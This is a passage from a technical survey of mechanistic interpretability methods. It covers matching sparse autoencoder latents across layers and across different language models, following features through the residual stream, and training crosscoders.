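Only $\sum fg$ depends on both latents in a pair, so the researcher calculates the other sums just once for each latent. The search can then go through the 12 × 24 = 288 pairs of layers one at a time. Each pair of layers has about 604 million pairs of latents, whose sums fit into 2.4 gigabytes. After each one, the researcher updates every latent's best score and partner in both directions and discards the rest.

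Sparsity saves even more storage and computation. Suppose 50 latents are active per layer on each token. Over a million tokens, the 36 SAEs then produce 1.8 billion nonzero activations, which take about 14 gigabytes to store with their positions, compared with 3.5 terabytes for a full table that includes the zeros. Only latents active on the same token add anything to $\sum fg$, so each token requires 2,500 multiplications per pair of layers instead of 604 million.

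Restricting the search to a window of layers reduces the work further. The range suggested earlier for these depths runs from the layer with the same number to the layer at the same relative depth. With two extra layers on either side, it covers 133 of the 288 pairs of layers. But a window can miss the features that moved furthest, so latents without a good match inside it need to be compared with the remaining layers too. So does a random sample of the other latents, since they may have better matches outside the window.

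Correlations between very rare latents are unreliable however many tokens are sampled. Two latents that are each active on only one token have a correlation of 1 if it is the same token. Ognev and colleagues match only latents that are active at least 10 times. Even a common latent has fewer independent observations than tokens, because tokens from the same document resemble each other. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore average squares and products within each document and resample whole documents to obtain confidence intervals. In an all-layer search, this is practical only for the best few candidates for each latent, because it requires separate sums for every document.

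### Models with different tokenizers

The sums run over positions at which both networks have processed the same text. If the tokenizers differ, the researcher has to find these positions first. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, do this with an algorithm that goes through both token sequences in parallel. It pairs the next tokens if they decode to the same text, and otherwise adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the texts match. For example, if one tokenizer encodes "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the algorithm adds "9" to the second side. It then keeps only the last activation on each side, which in the second model is the one at "9", because by then the network has processed the whole number.

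On 1,000 text samples, the method aligned 99.2 per cent of sequences for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. Most failures involved chat transcripts, often with emoji, curly quotation marks or other special characters. After a failure, the algorithm keeps what it has already aligned and drops the rest of the sequence.

Ognev and colleagues extended the algorithm to four models at once and made it ignore differences in capitalisation and spacing. Of about 4 million aligned windows, 93 per cent contained just one token in every model. The nine text chunks that failed contained either very long numbers or scripts such as Khmer, whose characters some tokenizers split into several tokens.

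The method systematically discards certain positions, including the early fragments of words and numbers that at least one model splits. A latent that responds mainly to these fragments loses many of its activations from the comparison and may appear to have no counterpart. This should affect few latents in English prose, but it could affect more in code or in languages whose words split into many tokens.

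### Earlier searches with neurons

Before SAEs, researchers matched individual neurons by correlation. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2016) did this for networks with identical architectures. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) looked for units common to a collection of vision models, and Ognev and colleagues place it in the same tradition of unit matching.

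Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues applied the approach to language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). Wang and colleagues report that Gurnee's team found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal across transformers trained from different random starts, and that matching neurons usually sat at similar depths. The networks could still share many features, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can only match well if another network combines the same things in one neuron.

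Between Pythia and Mamba, Wang and colleagues found almost no matching neurons, so they relied on SAE latents for their main search.

### Pythia and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, with a 24-layer Mamba model of 130 million parameters. Both models use the same tokenizer, were trained on the same dataset, and have a 768-dimensional residual stream. They trained an SAE after every layer of both models and recorded the latents' activations on 1 million tokens of web text. For each Pythia latent, they kept the highest correlation with any latent in any Mamba layer.

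They also made two comparisons to estimate the highest score they could reasonably expect. In one, they replaced Mamba with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed. In the other, they kept the same Pythia model and retrained only the SAEs.

| Pythia latents compared with | Mean maximum correlation |
|---|---|
| Retrained SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a retrained Pythia model | 0.76 |
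| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the SAEs. Retraining them on an unchanged network lowers the mean score by 0.19, retraining the network lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.02. Over 60 per cent of the Pythia latents scored nearly the same with Mamba as with the retrained Pythia model, and more than 30 per cent had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95.

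The true difference may be slightly larger than 0.02, because the Mamba search covered 24 layers and the Pythia search only 12, and a wider search finds more matches by chance. Repeating the comparison with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, gave similar results with somewhat lower correlations. Wang and colleagues think the SAEs may have caused the drop.

A latent from layer $\ell$ of Pythia most often had its best partner around layer $2\ell$ of Mamba, the same relative depth. Wang and colleagues think this supports the idea that one model's internal structure is a stretched version of another's. Unlike the whole-layer results of Csordás and colleagues for two Qwen models, this pattern comes from individual latents, so a few strong directions cannot produce it alone.

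The comparison between Mamba and Pythia is weaker evidence about transformers of different depth. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia because each one combines the work of attention and an MLP, but it is no larger overall, so it divides a similar amount of computation among more layers. A 24-layer transformer has twice as many attention modules and MLPs as a 12-layer one, and could use the extra ones for computations the 12-layer model doesn't perform.

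The search in the other direction deviated a little from equal relative depth. The first five layers of Mamba tended to match the first two of Pythia, and the first seven tended to match the first three. At equal relative depth, these would be the first four and first six layers of Mamba. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba using a larger share of its layers for simple features. Simple features also match more easily, so the average score was higher from Mamba to Pythia than from Pythia to Mamba.

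### Why complex features score lower

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of Pythia latents from 1 to 5, based on the ten passages that activated each one most. A latent for an opening bracket would get a 1, and one for feelings of togetherness in many different contexts would get a 5. Latents with higher ratings tended to have lower maximum correlations, both with Mamba and with the retrained Pythia model. Latents with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, while many complex ones scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Most latents below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning.

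Two latents for a broad theme can activate on the same passages but most strongly on different ones. This lowers their correlation even if a person would give both the same label. A fixed threshold of 0.8 would therefore exclude many complex features that the networks share. Scores also fell with depth in Pythia, probably because later layers hold more complex features, so the same threshold would make late layers look less universal than early ones.

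Wang and colleagues correct for complexity by taking each latent's score with Mamba and subtracting its score with the retrained Pythia model. If complexity lowers both scores equally, the difference shows the effect of the architecture. For 90 per cent of the latents, the difference was between −0.22 and 0.14. A comparison of networks with different depths could use the same correction, but the correction requires a retrained copy of one network and another full set of SAEs.

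### Comparing every pair of layers separately

Lan and colleagues also compared many pairs of layers, but they matched latents separately for each pair and never took the maximum over all pairs.

For each pair of layers, they paired every latent with its best match in the other network, filtered the pairs, and put each network's decoder vectors in a matrix, with paired latents in the same row of both. They then applied SVCCA to the two matrices and, for comparison, repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled pairs.

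Lan and colleagues filtered out punctuation latents, many-to-one matches (in which several latents share a partner), and pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common. They report that 10 to 30 per cent of pairs remained. For Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, between 1,880 and 7,553 of 32,768 latents remained, or 6 to 23 per cent. The high similarity scores apply only to the pairs that passed these filters.

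Lan and colleagues found an SVCCA similarity of 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. They count layers from zero, so these layers are at relative depths of 0.46 and 0.52. A stricter measure, which correlates the distances between decoder vectors in one network with those in the other, gave only 0.195, though shuffled pairs scored below 0.001. For the two Pythia models, almost every pair of layers scored above the shuffled baseline, excluding each model's first layer.

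Unlike the other layers, the first layer of each model, layer 0, did no better than chance against any layer of the other model, including the other layer 0. Lan and colleagues suggest that layer 0 contains few meaningful features to compare. But Wang and colleagues found their highest activation correlations in the first three layers of Pythia, so early latents do have counterparts that respond to the same tokens. The mismatch at layer 0 seems to be in how the decoder vectors are arranged, so a search across all layers by activation should still include it.

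The two measures also disagreed when Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of the Gemma models in *Semantic Convergence*. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Average activation correlation before filtering peaked at 0.70, between layer 22 of the smaller model and layer 39 of the larger, although layer 39 had some of the lowest SVCCA scores. Activation correlations are the better guide to where particular features have counterparts, because SVCCA compares the features as a group.

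Poorly trained SAEs can greatly change the results. Lan and colleagues mostly used public SAEs for Pythia, trained on about 8 billion tokens. When they trained their own on 100 million tokens, only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs survived the filtering. They also compared one of their own SAEs with a public one at each layer of the same Pythia-70m model, and found almost no similarity at layers 2 and 4. An all-layer search depends on dozens of SAEs, and a few bad ones could shift many matches to neighbouring layers or make a region of the network seem to lack counterparts.

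### Recent comparisons at one layer

Two 2026 studies of larger models returned to comparing one layer per model. Jiralerspong and Bricken recorded activations near the middle of each network. Ognev and colleagues recorded them at about 85 per cent of depth in four models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Besides their shared dictionary, they tested ordinary matching between separately trained SAEs, so their numbers can be compared with those of Wang and colleagues.

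Ognev and colleagues found a median best correlation of 0.45 between latents of different models. Two SAEs trained with different random seeds on the same Qwen model reached 0.77. The drop from the same model to a different model was therefore 0.32, compared with 0.07 in the study by Wang and colleagues. Counting only mutual matches raised the same-model figure to 0.87. Matching the raw coordinates of the residual streams gave 0.14.

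Searching a single layer could explain part of this larger drop, because some latents may have better partners a few layers away. But the four models also differ in tokenizer, developer and training data, while Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Recording activations late in the network probably lowers the scores too, since complex features are more common there. An all-layer search on the same four models would show how much of the drop comes from depth.

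### Copies of one feature in several layers

When a feature persists for several layers, the SAE at each layer learns its own latent for it, and the search treats them as separate. In the invented networks S and D, the feature is readable after layers 2 to 4 of S and layers 5 to 9 of D, so it has three latents in S and five in D. Suppose these latents correlate as follows.

| | D5 | D6 | D7 | D8 | D9 |
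|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| S3 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| S4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

One-way matching finds a partner for all three latents in S and all five in D. Mutual matching pairs only S3 with D6 and S4 with D8. The latent in S2 fails because its best partner, D6, correlates more strongly with S3, even though the correlation between S2 and D6 is 0.90. Three of the five latents in D also fail. A researcher who counts them as unmatched would conclude that D has features S lacks, when both networks have the same single feature.

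Greedy matching also pairs S2 with D5, but leaves two latents in D unmatched. This often happens when one network is deeper and keeps its features for more layers. The percentage of unmatched latents then rises with the difference in depth, regardless of what the networks have learned.

The copies also make the matched layer less informative. S writes the feature at layer 2 and D at layer 5, but the highest correlation is between layers 3 and 6, where the two SAEs' versions of the feature happen to be most similar. The next-best score for S3 is only 0.01 lower, and a different sample of text could reverse the order. Reporting every layer whose correlation is within the margin of error of the highest shows this uncertainty better than reporting only the best layer. Grouping the copies within each network before matching would solve the counting problem, if the researcher can follow a feature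 from layer to layer.

### Several latents with the same partner

Many-to-one matches can also be common within one layer. Lan and colleagues found 26,578 pairs between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 1 of Pythia-160m that passed the filter for punctuation and shared words, and 5,853 remained after they removed many-to-one matches. The same step raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35 at another pair of layers, but it made little difference at most layer pairs. In the Gemma comparison by Son and colleagues, the score peaked at 0.73 with greedy one-to-one matching and at 0.69 when latents could share partners.

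Some of these matches are wrong. The search returns the most correlated latent even when no true counterpart exists, and a broad, frequently active latent can become the default match for many others. Other matches are correct but incomplete. When one SAE splits a feature into three narrow latents, all three should match the broad latent in the other network, but mutual matching keeps only the best match and rejects the other two.

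Absorption has a similar effect. It occurs when an SAE has a general latent and a more specific one, and the general latent stays off wherever the specific one is active. For example, a city latent might stay off for Paris because a Paris latent covers both meanings. Suppose the other network's SAE keeps the two meanings fully separate, so its city latent is also active on Paris, and let $\varphi$ be the share of that latent's squared activation that falls on Paris. In the idealised model of Suvorikova and colleagues, that latent has a similarity of $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ with the first SAE's incomplete city latent and $\sqrt{\varphi}$ with its Paris latent. If $\varphi$ is more than one half, the search matches "cities" with "Paris".

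Suvorikova and colleagues allow a latent to have several counterparts. They give each latent a weight equal to its average squared activation and use optimal transport to distribute that weight among the latents of the other SAE. A broad latent can then send a third of its weight to each of three narrow ones, so all three count as its counterparts. They tested the method only on SAEs from the same place in the same model, but the version based on activations doesn't need a shared basis and should work between networks. Running it on every layer at once would take a lot of compute, so it is more realistic as a second step, after the search has narrowed a latent's possible counterparts to a few.

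### Latents for single tokens

A latent that responds to one particular token can have a good match in almost any layer of the other network, because the starting vector already identifies the token and that information often remains readable for many layers. Such a latent may correlate at 0.95 or more with latents in half of the other network's layers, so the best-matching layer is weak evidence of where either network computes anything.

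These latents also inflate the average. They made up most of the near-perfect matches between Pythia and Mamba, so the mean of 0.74 partly reflects how many simple latents the SAEs learned. The text alone can produce such latents. Lan and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also learn interpretable latents, mostly for single tokens. So two networks could share many latents without having learned anything in common.

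As a control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs from a trained Pythia-70m with SAEs from a randomised copy. Only about 1 per cent of pairs survived the filtering, and their similarity was very low. This suggests that their main results reflect what the models learned. The control is less decisive than it looks, because only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs survived even between trained models when the SAEs were trained on the same small amount of text.

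Punctuation causes a further problem, because a network can use a punctuation mark to store information about the words before it. In an example from Lan and colleagues, one latent responds to the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" and another to the one in "that cat ate!" The first may represent names and the second food. If the sample contains few exclamation marks, the two latents can correlate strongly and look like the same feature.

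Removing every latent that responds to punctuation goes too far, because it would discard the latent for the last comma in a list. That latent belongs to the structural type that Chen and colleagues could transfer fairly consistently between GPT-2 models. A more selective test is to calculate how much of a latent's variation the current token explains. A latent that is equally active on every occurrence of a token is a token detector, and the researcher can leave it out when estimating how far features shift in depth. A latent that is active on only some commas depends on context and should stay in the search.

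## Following a feature through one network's residual stream

An all-layer search finds a separate latent for a feature at every layer where an SAE can detect it, so a deeper network can seem to have features that a shallower one lacks. To avoid this, a researcher can first link the latents that represent one feature at successive layers of a network into a track, which has a start, a span and an end. The researcher can then compare the two networks track by track.

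### Same direction or same inputs

Two latents at different layers of one network may count as the same feature if their decoder vectors point the same way, or if they are active on the same inputs. Comparing directions between separately trained networks is meaningless, but it makes sense between layers of one network because they share a residual stream. If layer 3 adds a vector and no later component changes it, the vector still points the same way after layer 9.

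In practice, directions change with depth. Suppose features P and Q both rotate by 20 degrees per layer in the same plane.

| After layer | Direction of P | Cosine with P after layer 4 | Direction of Q | Cosine with P after layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | (0.50, −0.87) | 0.50 |
| 5 | (0.94, 0.34) | 0.94 | (0.77, −0.64) | 0.77 |
| 6 | (0.77, 0.64) | 0.77 | (0.94, −0.34) | 0.94 |
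| 7 | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 |

P's closest match in the next layer is always P itself, with a cosine of 0.94. But a researcher who compares layer 4 directly with layer 6 or 7 will match P with Q. After layer 7, Q has exactly the direction that P had after layer 4.

Activation correlation avoids this error because it does not depend on direction, but it can produce the opposite error. A layer might use the feature "this word names a month" to compute "a number is likely to come next". The latents for these two features could be active on nearly the same tokens, and correlation would then join them into one track even though the network uses them differently.

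The rotation in real models can be large. For 17 concepts in 29 models, Henry computed a direction for each concept by taking the difference between the average activations on sentences with and without it. He then compared the directions at the start and end of each region of depth where the concept formed, and the average cosine was 0.285. Estimation error explains little of this, since two estimates from separate halves of the sentences agreed at 0.970 in most of the models checked. However, Henry measured that agreement where the signal was clearest, and the directions at the start of a region are noisier. The largest change between neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about 0.62, so even a method that compares only adjacent layers could lose a feature there.

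These directions come from labelled sentences, and they may rotate because the network replaces one cue for the concept with another. Henry (2026) found in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that some concepts were easiest to detect at two separate depths, and that the average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. The paper does not establish whether one direction had rotated or the network had formed two features, and cosines alone can't distinguish these cases.

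### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which links latents by direction and needs no text. It takes the weights of two SAEs with the same number of latents and gives each latent in one layer exactly one partner in the other. If the columns of $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the decoder vectors for layers A and B, the method looks for the reordering $P$ that brings the columns closest together:

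$$P_{A \to B} = \arg\min_P \; \| D_A - D_B P \|^2$$

This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms can solve. In their main experiments, Balagansky and colleagues also included the encoder vectors. Decoder vectors alone worked about as well, but encoder vectors alone worked poorly.

The method also tries to account for scale. Activations in the residual stream grow with depth, but decoder vectors usually have unit length at every layer. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, latent $i$ has a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and stays at zero until its input exceeds it. These thresholds grow along with the activations, so Balagansky and colleagues fold them into the weights:

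$$e_i' = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

where $e_i$, $b_i$ and $d_i$ are the latent's encoder vector, offset and decoder vector. The latent's activation shrinks by a factor of $\theta_i$ and its decoder vector grows by the same factor, so the SAE's output stays the same. The distances between decoder vectors do change. For two unit vectors, the squared distance after folding is

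$$\theta_i^2 + \theta_j^2 - 2\,\theta_i\,\theta_j \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

A one-to-one assignment uses every latent once, so the first two terms have the same total however it pairs them. With decoder vectors alone, the method therefore maximises the sum of $\theta_i \theta_j \cos(d_i, d_j)$ over the matched pairs. This gives more weight to latents with high thresholds, and the method tends to pair them with each other. If every threshold doubled between two layers, every term in the sum would double and the best assignment would stay the same, so folding can affect the matches only because thresholds differ from latent to latent.

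The evidence on how much folding helps is mixed. Balagansky and colleagues found that it improved matches across Gemma 2 2B. In a later test on two adjacent layers, Laptev and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, found that it had almost no effect on the assignment in most variants. Folding did help when they then used the matches to convert activations from one layer's scale to the next layer's.

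Balagansky and colleagues judged the matches by having a language model compare published descriptions of the paired latents, with about 1,600 comparisons along 100 tracks. Almost no pairs had the same meaning in the early layers, and the number that did began to rise only after about layer 10 of 26. The researchers attribute the poor early matches mainly to differences between the SAEs. The average number of active latents per token was 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 in the first five layers, and choosing SAEs with more even averages improved the results. But the averages from the sixth layer to the second-to-last all lie between 68 and 83, so uneven averages cannot fully explain why matching kept failing until about the tenth layer.

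Rotation may be part of the reason. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites measurements by Fernando and Guitchounts in which early layers mostly rotated the stream, much more so than late layers. The descriptions may also have been wrong, since paired latents in the early layers were active together more often than one would expect from the judge's verdicts.

SAE Match can follow a feature over several layers by chaining assignments:

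$$P_{A \to C} \approx P_{B \to C}\, P_{A \to B}$$

Balagansky and colleagues started from layers 10, 12 and 20 and found that matched latents kept similar meanings for about five layers. At longer distances, chaining matches from layer to layer did worse than matching latents between the two end layers directly. The opposite happens with P and Q, so directions in the later layers of Gemma 2 presumably rotate slowly enough that errors in the chain matter more than the rotation. If each link is correct 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, 59 per cent of tracks are still correct after five links and 35 per cent after ten.

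SAE Match also gives every latent a partner even if its feature has ended, so a track never stops and may continue with an unrelated feature. The researcher can reject pairs whose decoder vectors are too far apart, but typical distances vary between layers, so each pair of layers needs its own cutoff.

Balagansky and colleagues also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the stream before the layer, reordered the latents, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From the tenth layer on, this barely hurt the model's predictions, but it did no better than passing on the earlier layer's reconstruction without any matching. The test is weak evidence that the pairs are correct, because a single late layer changes the stream so little.

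### Feature flow

Laptev and colleagues' method for finding a feature's origin, which compares a latent with the preceding stream and with the attention and MLP outputs, can also build tracks. For a latent with decoder vector $d$, the similarity to each earlier point is

$$s_X = \max_k \; d^\top d_k^{X}, \qquad X \in \{R, A, M\}$$

where $R$ is the preceding residual stream, $A$ the attention output, $M$ the MLP output, and $d_k^X$ the decoder vectors of the SAE at that point. The researcher links the latent to its closest match in the preceding stream and repeats the step back to the first layer. Laptev and colleagues call the result a flow graph.

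Feature flow matches each latent to its nearest predecessor. Unlike in SAE Match, several latents can share a predecessor, so tracks can branch. In Gemma 2 2B, these matches predicted layer 15 activations from layer 14 better than any one-to-one assignment that Laptev and colleagues tried.

Laptev and colleagues first tested whether latents with similar directions tend to be active together. For every active latent on tokens from four datasets, they checked which of its closest matches at the three earlier points were also active. The similarity scores mostly followed this pattern. For example, $s_A$ differed significantly between latents with only the MLP match active and latents with the attention match active as well, in every dataset and layer. But the most common case was a latent with no active match. They suggest stray activations or matching errors as the cause. Rotation could have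 the same effect, because it can make an unrelated latent the closest match.

In a second test, the researchers removed the matched predecessor from the stream at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. If a latent had active matches in both the stream and a component, removing one of them reduced its activation less, and the researchers usually had to remove all of them to switch it off.

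The start of a track can also vary from token to token, so a single start layer is only a typical value. When a latent's only active match on one token was in attention, there was a 45 per cent chance of also finding an active match in the preceding stream on other tokens.

Where a track starts can depend heavily on the cutoff for $s_R$. Laptev and colleagues trace a latent about particle physics back from layer 24, counting layers from zero. At layer 17, $s_R$ is 0.48 and $s_M$ is 0.79, and at layer 7 they are 0.30 and 0.82. In their steering experiments, they end a track where $s_R$ falls below 0.5, which would make this one start at layer 17. With a cutoff of 0.45, it would start at layer 7. The latents' descriptions support the longer track, since they concern particle physics at every layer from 7 onward. Without any cutoff, the track continues back to layer 0, where the closest match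 is a latent for neglect or care within families.

Feature flow also gives a rough comparison between networks. In both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, Laptev and colleagues saw three stages: early layers where the origins of latents are unclear, middle layers that form many features, and late layers that mostly pass them on. The boundaries fall after 6 and 16 of 26 layers in Gemma (relative depths of 0.23 and 0.62) and after 9 and 17 of 32 in Llama (0.28 and 0.53). Attention seemed to create many more features in Llama, but the researchers suspect they had not trained their own attention SAEs for Gemma well enough. Comparing which component starts a track therefore requires SAEs of similar quality in both networks.

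### Links based on activations

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) link latents by the inputs that activate them. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and correlated each latent with every latent in the next layer's SAE, about 6 billion pairs in total. They count a latent as passing through if its highest correlation with a latent in the next layer is at least 0.95. It disappears if it has no such match in the next layer, and appears if it has none in the previous one. They had briefly tried cosine similarity between decoder vectors but found the early results unpromising.

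One track contains a latent for panic at six successive points, starting with the embedding, before any layer has run. Neighbouring latents in this track correlate at 0.97 to 0.99, but their automatic descriptions vary much more, from "instances of the word 'panic'" to "a sense of urgency or crisis". Two other latents both respond to the letters "aur" and correlate at 0.998, but one is described as "names followed by a country or position". A language model that compares only such descriptions, as in the evaluation of SAE Match, would reject correct matches.

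At each layer, more than half of the latents had no partner, and in the later layers the figure reached 80 per cent. SAE Match, by contrast, worked best in the later layers. The two studies used different models and different criteria for a match. Early layers have many latents for single tokens, which easily reach the 0.95 cutoff. Complex features are more common in later layers, and Wang and colleagues found that latents for such features correlate less even between copies of the same network. A high cutoff therefore ends many tracks in later layers too soon. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which follows latents through training instead of through layers, accepts matches from 0.5. Running SAE Match and the method with the 0.95 cutoff on the same model would show how much of their disagreement comes from the criteria.

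The first and last latents in a track can be much less correlated than neighbouring latents are. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, after subtracting their means, and these angles can add up along the track. For the six panic latents, the five angles between neighbours total about 50 degrees, so the correlation between the first and last latents could be as low as about 0.64. The true value is probably much higher, but confirming this requires measuring it directly.

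Some features gradually change which inputs they respond to. Balcells and colleagues found a latent after layer 2 that responds to the word "evidence" in many contexts, and one after layer 4 that responds only to evidence in court. They detect such cases with two one-sided measures. Necessity is the share of the later latent's active tokens on which the earlier latent is also active, and sufficiency is the share of the earlier latent's active tokens on which the later one is also active. High necessity with low sufficiency suggests that the feature has become more specific. If two earlier latents both have high necessity for a later one, the later one may combine them. For example, one latent for the Baltic region and another mainly for Estonian place names were active nearly every time a latent for Estonia was active in the next layer.

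The method needs a lot of text, because most pairs of latents are rarely active together. Between two middle layers, 86 per cent of pairs were active together on 10 or fewer of the 10 million tokens. But increasing the sample to 100 million tokens barely changed the correlations.

Balcells and colleagues also tested whether latents that disappeared were still in the stream but missed by the next SAE. They took the part of the stream that this SAE failed to reconstruct and projected it onto each lost latent's decoder vector, but found no sign of the missing features. This check could miss a feature whose direction had changed. They also set individual latents to zero and measured the effect one layer later. More strongly correlated pairs showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak, so the links do not prove that one latent causes the next.

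### One SAE for all layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) train a single SAE on residual stream activations taken after every layer. The SAE receives one layer's activation vector at a time and uses the same encoder and decoder for all layers, so a latent's activations at successive layers form a track without any matching. Training takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for each layer on the same number of tokens, and the reconstructions are of similar quality.

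If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$ after layer $\ell$, the share of its activity at that layer is

$$p_j(\ell \mid t) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

The variance of this distribution over layers measures how widely the latent's activity is spread. It is zero if the latent is active at only one layer.

Lawson and colleagues found that a latent was typically active at one layer on one token and at a different layer on another. They had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at many layers. The variance in layer for an average latent was 54 to 88 per cent of the variance for all latents together, depending on the model. But on a single token, the variance was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the latent's overall variance.

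Averaging a latent's activity over tokens can make it seem to last for many more layers than it does. If a latent is active only after layer 3 on half of its tokens and only after layer 7 on the other half, its average profile runs from layer 3 to layer 7, even though it is active at only one layer on each token. Measuring the span on each token first and then averaging the spans avoids this error.

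A feature can persist through more layers than the short span over which any one latent is active. Each latent has one fixed direction, so if a feature rotates between layers, different latents represent it at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a set of learned maps that convert each layer's activations to the basis of the last layer. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on single tokens, but the overall pattern remained. Either the maps do not fully correct the rotation or something else also keeps the spans short.

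One such cause could be the limit on active latents. The SAE first rescales every vector to the same variance, then keeps only the 32 strongest latents for each. If a feature keeps its size while the rest of the stream grows, its rescaled activation shrinks and may drop out of the top 32, even though later layers can still read it.

### Comparing tracks between two networks

No published study seems to have matched tracks of SAE latents between two networks, so the procedure here draws on the methods above. The researcher should use the same method to build tracks in both networks, because each method has a different rule for ending a track.

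| Method | Input | Criterion | What ends a track |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Match | SAE weights | Direction | Nothing, unless the researcher adds a cutoff |
| Feature flow | SAE weights | Direction | Low similarity to the preceding stream |
| Adjacent-layer links | SAEs and millions of tokens | Activating inputs | Low correlation with the next layer |
| Multi-layer SAE | One new SAE, trained on all layers | Direction | The latent stops being active |

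Linking adjacent layers by activation is probably safest, since rotation does not break the links. The researcher should also check the correlation between the two ends of each track.

In the invented networks S and D, the links join three latents after layers 2 to 4 of S, which has 6 layers, and five latents after layers 5 to 9 of D, which has 12. To compare the spans, let each recording stand for the layer that has just run. A track from layer $a$ to layer $b$ of a network with $L$ layers then covers the interval

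$$I = \left[ \frac{a-1}{L},\; \frac{b}{L} \right]$$

and the overlap of two tracks is the length they share divided by the length they cover together:

$$O = \frac{| I_S \cap I_D |}{| I_S \cup I_D |}$$

The track in S runs from 0.17 to 0.67 of the network's depth, and the track in D runs from 0.33 to 0.75. The range they share has length 0.33 and the range they cover together has length 0.58, so the overlap is 0.33/0.58 = 0.57.

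Next, the researcher correlates the activations at the layer where each track is strongest. The share of the stream's variance that the latent explains is a better measure of strength than raw activation, which would be larger in late layers because the stream grows. Suppose this share is highest after layer 3 of S and layer 7 of D. In the earlier table, these two latents have a correlation of 0.92, so the networks share one feature and no copies remain unmatched. The highest of the table's 15 correlations is only slightly higher, at 0.93. Using one layer from each track also prevents longer tracks from having more chances to match well by luck.

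The researcher should use the correlation to decide whether two tracks match, and the overlap only to describe where they are. Also requiring a large overlap would again reject features that moved in depth. For example, two tracks with a correlation of 0.92 and no overlap represent a shared feature at different depths. If the correlation is only 0.1, the tracks don't match, even if a large overlap shows that they occupy the same part of their networks.

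The overlap is imprecise in shallow networks. If a slightly higher cutoff made the track in S start at layer 3 instead of layer 2, the overlap would rise from 0.57 to 0.80. The researcher should therefore recompute the overlap with several cutoffs.

Broken tracks are a bigger problem in deeper networks because the tracks have more links. If each link has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the track in S stays whole 90 per cent of the time and the track in D 81 per cent. However, Lawson and colleagues found that adjacent layers are more similar in larger models, so links may fail less often there. If two successive tracks in D both match the same track in S, the researcher should correlate them with each other and join them if they are active on the same inputs.

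The closest published work is Henry's study of concept formation, which records the start, peak and end of the regions where seven labelled concepts become detectable in 35 models. These regions are unsuitable for measuring overlap because the method divides the whole network among them, so a concept's first region always starts at the first layer and its last region always ends at the final one. Henry also leaves for later work whether the directions in different models align best at matching depths.

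Henry tested whether concepts peak in the same order in different models by comparing each of 29 models with the average order. The result depended on how he chose each concept's main region. The median rank correlation was 0.05, close to no agreement, when he used a score that combines several properties of the region, and 0.43 when he used the region with the highest peak. A comparison of tracks could be just as sensitive to how researchers define the strongest layer, so they should choose that definition before they look at the results.

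## Training one dictionary on many layers and both networks

Comparing tracks requires training an SAE for every layer, linking features between neighbouring layers and matching them between the two networks, and each step can introduce errors. A crosscoder combines these steps in one training run. It is a sparse dictionary in which each latent has one activation per token but a separate decoder vector for every recorded layer. A single latent can therefore capture a feature that persists for five layers, or one that two networks represent at different depths, without any later matching.

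### How a crosscoder works

Call every layer that the crosscoder covers, in either network, a recording point $p$, and write $x_p$ for the residual stream there. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the method, first normalise the activations at each layer separately so that all layers contribute comparably. The crosscoder multiplies each $x_p$ by that point's own encoder matrix and adds the results:

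$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_p W_e^{p}\, x_p + b_e \Big)$$

Each point also has its own decoder matrix, which rebuilds the activations at that point from the shared latents:

$$\hat{x}_p = W_d^{p} f + b_d^{p}$$

Training minimises the total error plus a sparsity penalty,

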